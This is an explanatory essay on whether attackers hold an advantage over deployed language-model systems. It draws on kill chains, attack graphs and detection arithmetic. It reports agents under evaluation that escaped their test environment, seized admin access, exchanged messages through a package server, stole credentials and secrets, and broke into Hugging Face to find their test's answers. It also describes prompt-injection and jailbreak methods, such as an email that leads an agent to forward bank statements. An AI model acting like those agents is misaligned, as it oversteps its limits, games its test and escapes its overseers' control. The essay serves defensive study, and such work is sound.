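# Does the attacker's advantage hold for deployed language model systems?

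## What does "the attacker only needs to succeed once" claim?

The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attempt. People who protect computer networks have repeated it for decades. It now also comes up in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and behind agents, which act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The argument is roughly that some inputs get past a model's safeguards, nobody can list all of those inputs in advance, and so an attacker who keeps trying will win. The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the saying alone doesn't establish the third.

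### Where the saying comes from

The idea goes back at least to the 1970s. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, drew on his work in US Air Force "tiger teams", groups that were authorized to try to break into military computers. In every case he had seen, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. When one manufacturer corrected the flaws, the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell concluded that penetrating and patching was an unbalanced contest, because the designer has to find "all the holes" and the enemy "but one remaining hole".

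He was criticising the practice of hunting for holes one at a time, so this early version of the saying applied to defenders who work that way. His alternative was a security kernel, a small body of code that controls every access to information and that engineers can check against a mathematical model. A defender with a correct kernel no longer has to guess which hole the enemy will find.

A famous wording of the claim comes from the IRA. In 1984 the group bombed a hotel in Brighton, killing five people but missing the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated ‘Real IRA’ needs to ‘get lucky’ only once* quotes the group as saying "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always". Schell had made the same point about computers five years earlier.

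By 2002 the idea had its present name, the defender's dilemma. *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, has a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". Its four principles, as listed in O'Reilly's table of contents, are that the attacker can pick the weakest point, probe for unknown weaknesses, strike at any time and ignore the rules. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) used the phrase as the title of a RAND report on cybersecurity policy, *The Defender's Dilemma*.

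Many practitioners dislike the saying. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender’s Advantage*, gives its usual modern phrasing, that defenders must be right all the time and attackers just once, in order to reject it. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, thinks it may be the most repeated truism in the field. He objects that it sorts systems into secure and insecure, when skilled defenders ask what an attack would cost and whether anyone would notice the attack.

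### The arithmetic behind it

The saying survives partly because a simple calculation supports it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

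With p = 1%, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries, a 63% chance in 100, and a 99.3% chance in 500. To hold the attacker to a 5% chance over 500 tries, the defender would have to cut p roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.01%, and the attacker could cancel that improvement by trying a hundred times as often.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) applies the same formula to routes into a system instead of repeated tries. If a route has three barriers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But if the system has 100 such routes, the attacker has about a 9.5% chance that at least one of them works. The alliance, an industry body, describes its numbers as illustrative. It also concedes that real routes are not independent, since one stolen set of credentials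 may open several.

Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* reaches a similar result by counting bugs. It imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, a slip that understates his case.) Even with ten thousand times the effort, Brian will probably miss the bug Paddy found, because different testers find different bugs. Anderson also lists ways out, including a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs and, like Schell, making the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly.

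This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, and that assumption is its weak point for language models. Suppose that 1% of forbidden requests always get through and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker whose request falls in the 99% gains nothing from 500 tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly (as a polynomial) with repeated samples in the ordinary case, and exponentially once the attacker injects adversarial text into the prompt. An attack success rate could serve as p in the formula only if it measures the share of attempts that work. Some rates instead measure the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works, which already includes the effect of repetition.

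### Four assumptions

Even where the formula fits, it gives only the chance that some attempt succeeds. To get from there to a win for the attacker, four further things have to hold:

1. One success produces the harm.
2. Failed attempts cost the attacker nothing.
3. The attacker can make an unlimited number of attempts.
4. The defender cannot act between the first success and the harm.

In a poorly segmented office network, one success comes close to producing the harm. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, describes the defender's dilemma there as the claim that an intruder has to exploit just one victim to compromise the enterprise. He grants that in most places a foothold on one machine quickly leads to the others. It is less clear that one success brings an attacker so close to the harm when the target is an agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt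 and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, as only the first step of an attack.

How much a failed attempt harms the attacker depends largely on where it happens. Schell pointed out that an attacker can perfect a break-in on a similar computer elsewhere and approach the real target only once the method works. Someone attacking a language model can similarly rehearse on a different model, though the results may not carry over. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the sturdier models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so an attacker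 who practises on an easy model may learn little about a hard one. Failures that others can see can also get the attacker caught. The Brighton bomb missed its main target, and police still traced the bomber through a palm print on a hotel registration card.

The number of attempts an attacker can make is separate from how much each one costs. An attacker gets few chances against an agent that reads an inbox once a day, however cheap each email is to send. A chat assistant with free sign-up allows many, until the operator limits attempts.

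Bejtlich counters that, in the time between an attacker's success and the resulting harm, a defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response. He calls this the intruder's dilemma. His argument assumes a trustworthy record, but Schell's team once broke into a system that kept a protected audit log and deleted its own traces from the log.

### The parts of a deployed system

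All four assumptions concern the operator's whole system, of which the model is one part. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example. A user asks an agent to deal with the emails that arrived overnight. One of them is from an attacker, who wrote it to make the agent look for the user's bank statements and send them on.

The model reads the messages and produces text, including requests to use tools. Training makes it more likely to ignore the attacker's email, but OpenAI describes robustness to such attacks as a hard, open problem. Classifiers are separate models that label an input or output as harmful or harmless. They can block the email before the model reads it or the reply before it is sent. Tools are the functions through which the agent acts, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. Permissions determine what those tools can reach, so an agent with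 no access to the bank statements cannot leak them, whatever the model writes.

Accounts tie activity to an identity that the operator can restrict or suspend. Logs record inputs, outputs and tool calls, and software or staff check them for signs of attack. People can then respond by disabling a tool, closing an account, warning a user or changing the model. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes one such response for OpenAI's browser agent. When the company's automated attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the model against it and uses the recorded attack to strengthen monitoring.

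An attacker who breaks the model has only made it write something it should not have. To steal the bank statements, the attacker also needs the agent to have access to them and a way to send them out, and the message must leave without being blocked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the attacker's needs as a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The company compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps refunds in software, and the cap holds even if the worker is deceived. A fixed limit like this is the closest thing an agent has to Schell's kernel, because engineers can check it without predicting what the model will do.

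Other safeguards are less certain to work. ChatGPT's Safe Url tries to detect when an agent that an attacker has persuaded is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. This depends on the detection working and, when confirmation is requested, on users reading what they approve. OpenAI's post gives no failure rate for either, so while it is good evidence that a system can stay secure after its model is fooled, it doesn't show how often that happens.

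A plain chat assistant offers fewer points at which to stop an attack, because it can't search a mailbox or send money. If the harm lies in the text of an answer, the user has that text once the model has written it and the output classifier has missed it.

### Two different attackers

The email agent and the chat assistant face different attackers. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that others kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions (reproduced in Maxime, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Usage still varies. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* cites a NIST taxonomy that calls a user's own attack "direct" prompt injection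 and an attack planted in content the model reads "indirect".

How the defender's dilemma applies depends on who is attacking whom. A user jailbreaks a model by giving it input that gets it to provide help its safeguards should refuse. Prompt injection, when the term is contrasted with jailbreaking, means that a third party hides instructions in content an agent reads in order to take over the agent's behaviour.

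A jailbreaker writes the prompt, reads the answer or refusal, and can reword the request in response. The jailbreaker can't see the system's classifiers and monitors, though a blocked answer reveals something about them. Jailbreakers usually want the output itself, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A failed attempt leaves a trace on the jailbreaker's account, so the operator can warn, slow down or ban that user, but the user may open another account.

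The injector is usually outside the conversation and sees much less. OpenAI says its browser agent might encounter planted text in emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any other web page. The injector can write in such places but does not normally see the user's request or how the agent responded to the text. The user's request affects the result. One email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked half the time in testing with one particular user request, which a real attacker would not get to choose. If the attack fails, the injector typically gets no feedback and cannot tell whether the agent ignored the text, a filter removed it or no agent ever read it.

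An injector also has a different aim, which is to make the agent do something with the user's access, such as forwarding a private email, sending money or deleting files. Thousands of agents may also read the same planted page. In that case, n in the formula is the number of agents that read the page, and a single success harms one user among many.

Penalties are harder to apply to injectors. A failed injection shows up in the victim's account, so suspending that account would punish the victim. The operator can block the page or the sender, and a website can remove the comment that carried the instructions, but the injector can post again under another name. Injectors are easier to penalize when they test an attack on the provider's own platform, because they have to do so as users. OpenAI says its monitors can catch such testing before anyone deploys the attack.

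## How do kill chains and attack graphs dispute the claim?

An intruder who gets past the first safeguard usually has to take more steps to reach their goal, and each step can reveal them. Most of the security researchers who dispute the defender's dilemma start from this observation. They accept that someone will eventually get in, but argue that an attacker who has done so is still far from succeeding.

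### One sign is enough

Bejtlich supports the intruder's dilemma by arguing that even a single compromised machine shows various signs of intrusion, any of which could start a response. The chance of discovery rises as the intruder moves on to other machines, so people are more likely to notice a big incident than a small one. He cautions that security teams often don't own the computers they protect and can't always see what happens on them.

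Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies & a Truth*, reversed the old saying, arguing that attackers have to "get it right through their entire attack" while defenders need to detect them only once. He calls this the attacker's dilemma. He argues that the old saying applies only to the initial entry, which is a small part of an attack. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) gives the attacker only a foothold, and a defender who cannot stop an unknown exploit may still recognise the behaviour that follows it.

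Both arguments hold only if the attacker has more to do after getting in. Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* grants that the saying is true if the attacker only cares about getting in once, or if the defender only tries to stop that first entry. It recommends putting more monitored barriers inside the network, so that the attacker has more to get past undetected. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* concedes that malicious code sometimes steals data such as passwords as soon as it runs, but adds that the attacker typically then uses the stolen data in a longer attack.

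### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, worked out the best-known list of what an intruder has to do. They worked for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and wrote about "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups that spend years trying to steal secrets. The term "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing it. The steps form a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. The version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

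1. **Reconnaissance.** The attackers choose and research their targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. **Weaponization.** They combine an exploit with a program for controlling a computer remotely, often inside a PDF or an Office document.
3. **Delivery.** They get the file to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB devices.
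4. **Exploitation.** The attackers' code runs, because the software has a flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor, which keeps the attackers' access open.
6. **Command and control.** The infected machine contacts a server that the attackers run, and they can now operate the machine by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attackers do what they came for. Usually they collect data and send it out, but they may also use the machine as a stepping stone to others.

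Attackers reach the seventh stage of the kill chain only by getting through the other six, so a defender who blocks any one stage stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage". They also list possible defenses for each stage. Against exploitation, for instance, software on the machine can detect the exploit, a patch can remove the flaw, and memory protection can interrupt the exploit once it starts.

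The kill chain paper also argues that an attacker's persistence can help the defender. Attackers who return repeatedly can't build everything afresh each time, so they reuse tools and servers, and a defender who has studied one attempt may recognise parts of the next. The paper therefore recommends that analysts examine even failed attacks in detail. A blocked email may contain a new exploit or backdoor that, if nobody studied it, would get through when it arrived by another route.

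Their evidence is a case from March 2009, when one group sent three malicious emails to Lockheed Martin in three weeks. The first went to five people and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. The second came a day later with a different subject line and through a different internet address, but it had the same sender, exploit and installer. The third had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about.

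The defenders blocked the third email on delivery, although the defender's dilemma implies that it should have succeeded. They could block it because the attackers had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, and it carried the same backdoor, which reported to the same server as before. Ten days later, Microsoft acknowledged the flaw that the email exploited, and it issued a patch in May.

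This is a single case, which the company selected, and attacks that nobody noticed can't be reported. Still, it exposes a problem with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success. Here p fell from one attempt to the next because the defenders learned from each failure. They would have learned much less from a group that replaced its address, installer, backdoor and server every time, but each attempt would have taken that group more effort. The argument therefore weakens if replacing tools becomes nearly as easy as reusing them.

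### The chance of staying unseen

The kill chain allows a calculation that mirrors the one behind the defender's dilemma. Suppose that an attack has k steps, that the defender detects each step with probability d, and that the detections are independent. The attacker stays unseen from beginning to end with probability:

(1 − d)^k

If a defender has an independent chance d = 20% of noticing each step of an attack with k = 7 steps, the attack has about a 21% chance of going unnoticed, so the defender would notice about 79% of such attacks.

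If the attacker runs ten such attacks, the chance of staying unseen in at least one is about 90%, which is the defender's dilemma. The chance of staying unseen in all ten is less than one in a million, which is the intruder's dilemma. Both dilemmas follow from the same numbers, and which one matters more depends on what a detection leads to. It may lead to nothing if it comes too late or if staff mistake it for another false alarm.

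The result depends heavily on k, which depends partly on how the modeller divides the attack into stages. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* mentions variants with up to eighteen stages. With k = 18 and the same d, the attacker's chance drops to 1.8%, although neither the attack nor the defences have changed. So k should count the separate opportunities to notice the attacker rather than the stages in the model. According to Magonia, one of the seven stages offers no such opportunity, presumably weaponization, which attackers can do on their own machines. With the remaining six stages, the attacker's chance is 26%.

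Attackers can also skip stages. In *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a Leiden University thesis named after a Russian hacking group, Paul Pols developed an eighteen-stage "unified kill chain". According to a summary of his work on CISO2CISO, a security website, his case studies show that attackers don't have to go through every stage in a fixed order. An attacker who skips a stage also avoids the controls that apply to it. Microsoft also says that attackers don't always follow every stage.

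An intruder who has bought a working password, for example, may not need a malicious file at all. That could remove weaponization, delivery, exploitation and installation, leaving three steps and raising the chance of going undetected from 21% to 51%. The summary of Pols's work recommends focusing on phases that occur often or that an attack path requires. An attack is still a chain on this view, but a defender can no longer count on stopping it at any step they choose.

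The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose half of all intruders can avoid every alarm, and the defender has a 40% chance of detecting the other half at each step. The average detection rate per step is still 20%, but 51% of intruders now go unseen, nearly all of them skilled. A defender who measured d on ordinary intruders would greatly overestimate the chance of detecting skilled ones.

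### Attack graphs

A kill chain describes one route, while an attack graph shows every route an attacker could take from a starting position to a goal, including routes that skip stages. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and colleagues, 2002) describes how to draw such graphs automatically. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reproduce that paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

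In these graphs, a node is a snapshot of the whole network, including which services run on which machines, what flaws they have, which machines can reach each other and what privileges the intruder has on each. An edge is a single action that turns one snapshot into another. Each action has preconditions. For example, to break into a machine through a flawed service, the intruder needs access to a machine that can reach the target, and the target must be running the service. Any path that ends in a snapshot where the intruder has reached the goal is an attack.

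The researchers used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. They gave it a model of the network and the claim that an intruder never gains full control of a particular machine. An ordinary model checker would return one counterexample, but they modified theirs to return all of them. The resulting graph covers every way an intruder could gain that control in the model, but it leaves out any flaw that nobody has entered into the model.

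Attack graphs grow quickly. The first example had two target machines and took about five seconds to process. With two more machines and four more kinds of attack, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, and took two hours.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) expresses the steps of an attack as rules of logic instead. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a suitable flaw, the program is running as a network service, and the attacker can reach that service. All three conditions must hold, so the defender can block the step by removing whichever is easiest. The team tested the tool on a real network with hundreds of users and found that software flaws allowed access that the network's policy prohibited. The administrators took measures to fix this.

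Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, turned these rules into graphs with "and" nodes and "or" nodes. An "and" node is a step that works only if several conditions all hold, and an "or" node is something the attacker can gain in any one of several ways. Each node now stands for one fact or one rule instead of the state of the whole network, so the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. The new tool handled 1,000 machines, whereas Sheyner's tool had produced a graph of 10 million edges for a network of ten machines with five flaws each.

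Real networks contain both kinds of node. The defender's dilemma describes a network as one large "or" node, in which any way in is enough, while the intruder's dilemma describes it as one large "and" node, in which every step must succeed.

### Cutting off the goal

A defender with an attack graph can look for a cut, a set of edges whose removal leaves no route to the goal. The example in Ou, Boyer and McQueen's paper is small enough to work through by hand. An attacker on the internet wants to control a workstation inside a company, and four edges matter:

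- **A** leads from the internet to the web server, through a flaw in the server's software.
- **B** leads from the web server to the file server, through a flaw in the file-sharing service.
- **C** also leads from the web server to the file server, through badly configured sharing permissions.
- **D** leads from the file server to the workstation, where a user runs a program that the attacker has tampered with.

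There are two routes, A–B–D and A–C–D. Removing either A or D closes both, so the smallest cut has one edge. Removing B and C together also closes both routes, but it takes two fixes instead of one, because removing only B or only C leaves the other route open. A defender who repairs flaws one at a time, starting with the file server, could easily end up making both fixes.

Now suppose the attacker can also reach the workstation directly with a malicious email (edge E). The defender then has to remove E as well as A or D, so the smallest cut has two edges. Each route that shares no edge with the others adds at least one more fix.

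With four or five edges, anyone can do this by eye. Fast algorithms exist for large graphs if the defender can remove each edge separately and wants to remove as few as possible. In practice, one type of attack often appears on many edges, and a single measure, such as a patch, removes them all. The defender then wants the smallest set of attack types that includes at least one from every route. Jha, Sheyner and Wing show in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that this is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem.

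Suppose one route uses attack types 1 and 2, a second uses 2 and 3, and a third uses 1 and 3. No single type appears on all three routes, but any two types include at least one from each route. With n types there are 2^n possible sets to check, or about a billion for n = 30. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

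Checking a proposed cut is still easy. The defender deletes the edges it covers and looks for a remaining route, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Jha and colleagues also give a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the attack type that appears in the most open routes. It may choose more types than necessary, but if no type appears in more than 100 of the distinct combinations of attacks that reach the goal, it chooses at most about 5.2 times as many as the smallest possible cut. The method requires counting those combinations, which is quick if the graph has no loops and no route uses the same attack twice.

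Cuts also apply to agents. In OpenAI's example of the stolen bank statements, every route to the theft passes through the agent's access to the statements, so removing that access is a cut of size one.

### Many routes, and the least watched one

The best-known remark about attack graphs favours the attacker. John Lambert of Microsoft titled a 2015 post *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, and added that attackers win as long as this is true. Lambert describes a network in which hundreds of people use one server. Attackers who take it over can collect the users' login credentials over time. Two of the users administer other machines, and on each of those machines the attackers can find the credentials of somebody who administers the company's most valuable system. A defender working from a list of important assets would guard that system carefully but might pay little attention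 to the two machines that lead to it.

The rest of the post is more favourable to defenders than the quotation suggests. Lambert advises them to draw the graph themselves and prune it, for instance by reducing the number of administrators, dividing up the network and requiring two-factor authentication. He thinks defenders "can have the upper hand", because they can know their own network fully while attackers have to study it piece by piece.

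In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins recounts that a year later he and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free tool that finds in seconds attack paths that used to take days or weeks to find by hand. Defenders use it, and so do consultants whom companies hire to attack their systems. Defenders no longer have an excuse for thinking in lists, but attackers who get inside can also find their way around much faster.

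Having many routes also undermines the formula (1 − d)^k, because an intruder can choose the route with the fewest alarms. Sheyner and colleagues calculated the effect for their two-machine network. The intruder wants full control of machine 2, which holds a database. A monitor watches traffic between the outside world and both machines, but nothing watches the link between the two. The researchers chose arbitrary chances of detection for each kind of attack when a monitor can see it: 80% for breaking into machine 1, 50% for creating a false trust relationship with machine 2, 95% for logging in through that relationship, and 20% for then taking full control.

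If the defender watched all four steps, an intruder who took this route would stay unseen 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8). But after breaking into machine 1, the intruder can carry out the rest of the attack where the defender isn't watching. Only the first step carries a risk of detection, so the chance of staying unseen is 20%. The other three detectors don't help because they aren't on the route the intruder takes.

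In the same model, a defender can cut the intruder's chance from 20% to 2.5% by monitoring the link between the two machines, while monitoring machine 2 itself only cuts it to 16%. With the link monitored, the intruder's best route is to attack machine 2 directly from outside, which has a 2.5% chance (0.5 × 0.05), compared with 0.5% for the route through machine 1. When a defender closes the least watched route, the intruder's chance falls only as far as the second-least watched route allows.

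These figures assume an intruder who always makes the best choice, and so knows where the monitors are. A real intruder may have to probe the network to find them, and a defender can detect the probing. Guessing is risky too. In the original network, where the link between the machines was unwatched, an intruder who went straight for machine 2 would have had a 2.5% chance of staying unseen instead of 20%.

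## When does a detection actually stop an attack?

The formula (1 − d)^k gives the chance that an attacker goes unseen, but detecting an attacker doesn't necessarily stop the attack. The intruder's dilemma is only the claim that one sign is enough to start a response, and the attacker may finish before the response does.

### The time condition

Three times matter. T_d runs from the intruder's entry to the first alarm, T_r from the alarm to containment (the point at which the intruder can no longer act), and T_a from entry to the harm. A detection stops the attack only if:

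T_d + T_r < T_a

In other words, when the alarm goes off, the defender has to respond faster than the attacker can finish.

Containment takes time, so a defender stops fewer attacks than it notices. In the earlier example, a defender with a 20% chance of noticing each of seven steps noticed 79% of attacks. Suppose each step takes an hour and containment takes three. An alarm during the last three steps then comes too late, so only the first four steps count, and the defender stops 59% of attacks. If containment takes six hours, only the first step counts, and the defender stops 20%. If the attacker speeds up to ten minutes a step, the whole attack takes 70 minutes, and a three-hour response always comes too late, even though the defender still notices 79% of attacks.

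T_a also depends on which harm the defender wants to prevent. Once a thief has copied a file, the damage is done. But a spy who also wants next month's files has to stay hidden, so even a late discovery prevents some of the harm. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues) mentions an attack on the water services of Maroochy Shire that went on for several months until someone discovered it by accident.

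Once an attacker has tricked the email agent into forwarding bank statements, sending them takes seconds. Staff cannot respond that quickly, so the response has to be automatic, such as a filter that holds the message before it leaves.

### How fast intruders move

Most published figures on attack speed come from companies that sell security products and investigate break-ins for their customers. One of them is Palo Alto Networks, whose investigation team is called Unit 42. The company's *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from break-in to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. In one case in five, it was less than an hour. The company also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage, and the simulated attack took 25 minutes to reach data theft.

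The 2026 edition of Unit 42's annual report gives a figure of 72 minutes, which VOI's *Palo Alto Networks* presents as the time in which attackers can now steal data with the help of AI. It shouldn't be read as a new average to compare with the two days. The same report found that about 65% of intruders first got in by targeting identities, for example with stolen passwords, and that 87% of attacks involved at least two areas, such as laptops and cloud services. Both patterns make T_d longer, because a login with a real password looks normal and signs in two systems may reach different teams.

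These numbers cover only the attacks that customers called the company about. They leave out intrusions that firms never noticed, and may leave out those that firms stopped by themselves in the first hour. The company also benefits if readers conclude that they need faster tools. The trend from nine days to two is still hard to explain by selection alone, unless the kind of customer who calls has changed a great deal.

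Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes one of the fastest cases. A criminal used AI agents in a ransomware attack on a company's network. The agents got in through a public interface, mapped the internal services, collected passwords from the company's code, used them to take administrator credentials, and ended up running the company's own cloud AI models. They used more than 50 known techniques and no new software flaw. The agents took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. A company that needs a full day to contain an intruder would have had plenty of time to stop the human teams, but it would have been too slow to stop the agents even if it had noticed them in the first minute.

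In one step of the attack Unit 42 describes, the agents tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems. Rules that protect those files from unapproved changes blocked them. Such rules work without an alarm, so their T_d and T_r are effectively zero. Unit 42 doesn't say when the victim noticed the attack.

The agents had also set up several independent ways back in, through login keys, cloud identities and the system that builds the company's software. Closing one achieves little, because T_r runs until the defender has closed them all. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to prepare automated procedures that revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze software builds and isolate cloud accounts all at once.

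Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence there, sounded less alarmed in an interview with Unit 42 after the February 2026 report. He said AI-assisted attacks had not yet reached a level that requires organisations to redesign their defences. That is probably right for a company that can already contain an intruder within minutes, but much less so for one whose staff must meet before they can act.

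### Three alarms at OpenAI and one at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, most of which led nowhere. The evaluation group METR counted about 700 agents that attacked the company directly over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

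OpenAI's published timeline shows how long Hugging Face had to respond. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server processed a malicious dataset and exposed its configuration. Within 26 minutes, working credentials were on the agents' shared message board. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By 00:50 on Monday, less than 33 hours after the first command, they had downloaded private source code. A team that responded a day after the first command could have protected the source code, but the agents would already have had access to the clusters.

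Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Language models sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals exposed the attack. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Lorica writes that warning signs had surfaced but were escalated too slowly. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

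Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore lengthen a defender's T_r.

OpenAI had its own chances to stop the agents. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the purpose. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. On 26 June some of them gained administrator rights on it. Three alerts followed:

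- **27 June.** A monitoring tool noticed a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** Artifactory had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders now discovered the administrator-level break-in, nine days after it happened. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running less than six hours after opening the incident. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw.
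- **19 July.** At 12:03 UTC the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself. At 17:34 they solved the challenge that the test had set them. At 17:37 responders began to stop the test runs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. That fairly describes the first two alerts, but the third came six days after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face. Each of the three failed for a different reason. On 27 June the staff understood much of what was happening but didn't treat it as an attack. On 5 July they acted quickly but removed the agents from one server and then let the tests start again. On 19 July they were right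 to intervene but took five and a half hours to begin.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July such a pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. It might not have changed anything on 27 June, when nobody doubted that the scan was real. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, but the page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents.

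### Nine real alarms among a thousand

People who watch alarms spend most of their time on false ones because of the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson brought to the attention of intrusion-detection researchers in 1999. This makes a real alarm easy to let pass, even though doing so looks careless afterwards.

Suppose that a system handles a million sessions, of which ten are hostile. A monitor catches 90% of hostile sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It raises nine true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 sessions, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,009 alarms in total, 0.9% are real. The general formula is:

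P(hostile | alarm) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of sessions that are hostile (the base rate), d is the share of hostile sessions that the monitor catches, and f is the false positive rate.

When attacks are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, and a better catch rate barely raises it. Even if the monitor caught all ten hostile sessions, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises the share to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms in a million sessions.

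The false alarms also use up time. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, all 1,009 take 168 hours, or about a month of work for one person. A real alarm in the middle of that queue waits two weeks for attention, even though the monitor raised it at once. Staff who hurry will shorten the wait but dismiss some of the nine real alarms.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose a second monitor, independent of the first and just as accurate, watches the same sessions, and staff look only at sessions that both monitors flag. False alarms fall from 1,000 to about one, while true alarms fall only from nine to about eight, so nearly nine alarms in ten are real. Hugging Face found its intruders by correlating signals in this way. The calculation is optimistic, since an unusual but innocent session may well set off both monitors. If the second signal comes from a later step of the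 attack, the defender also has to wait for it, which lengthens T_d.

### Where to set the alarm

Most monitors give each event a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and produces more false alarms. Laszka and colleagues turned the choice into a cost calculation. For a single system, the defender wants to make this sum as small as possible:

D·m + C·F(m)

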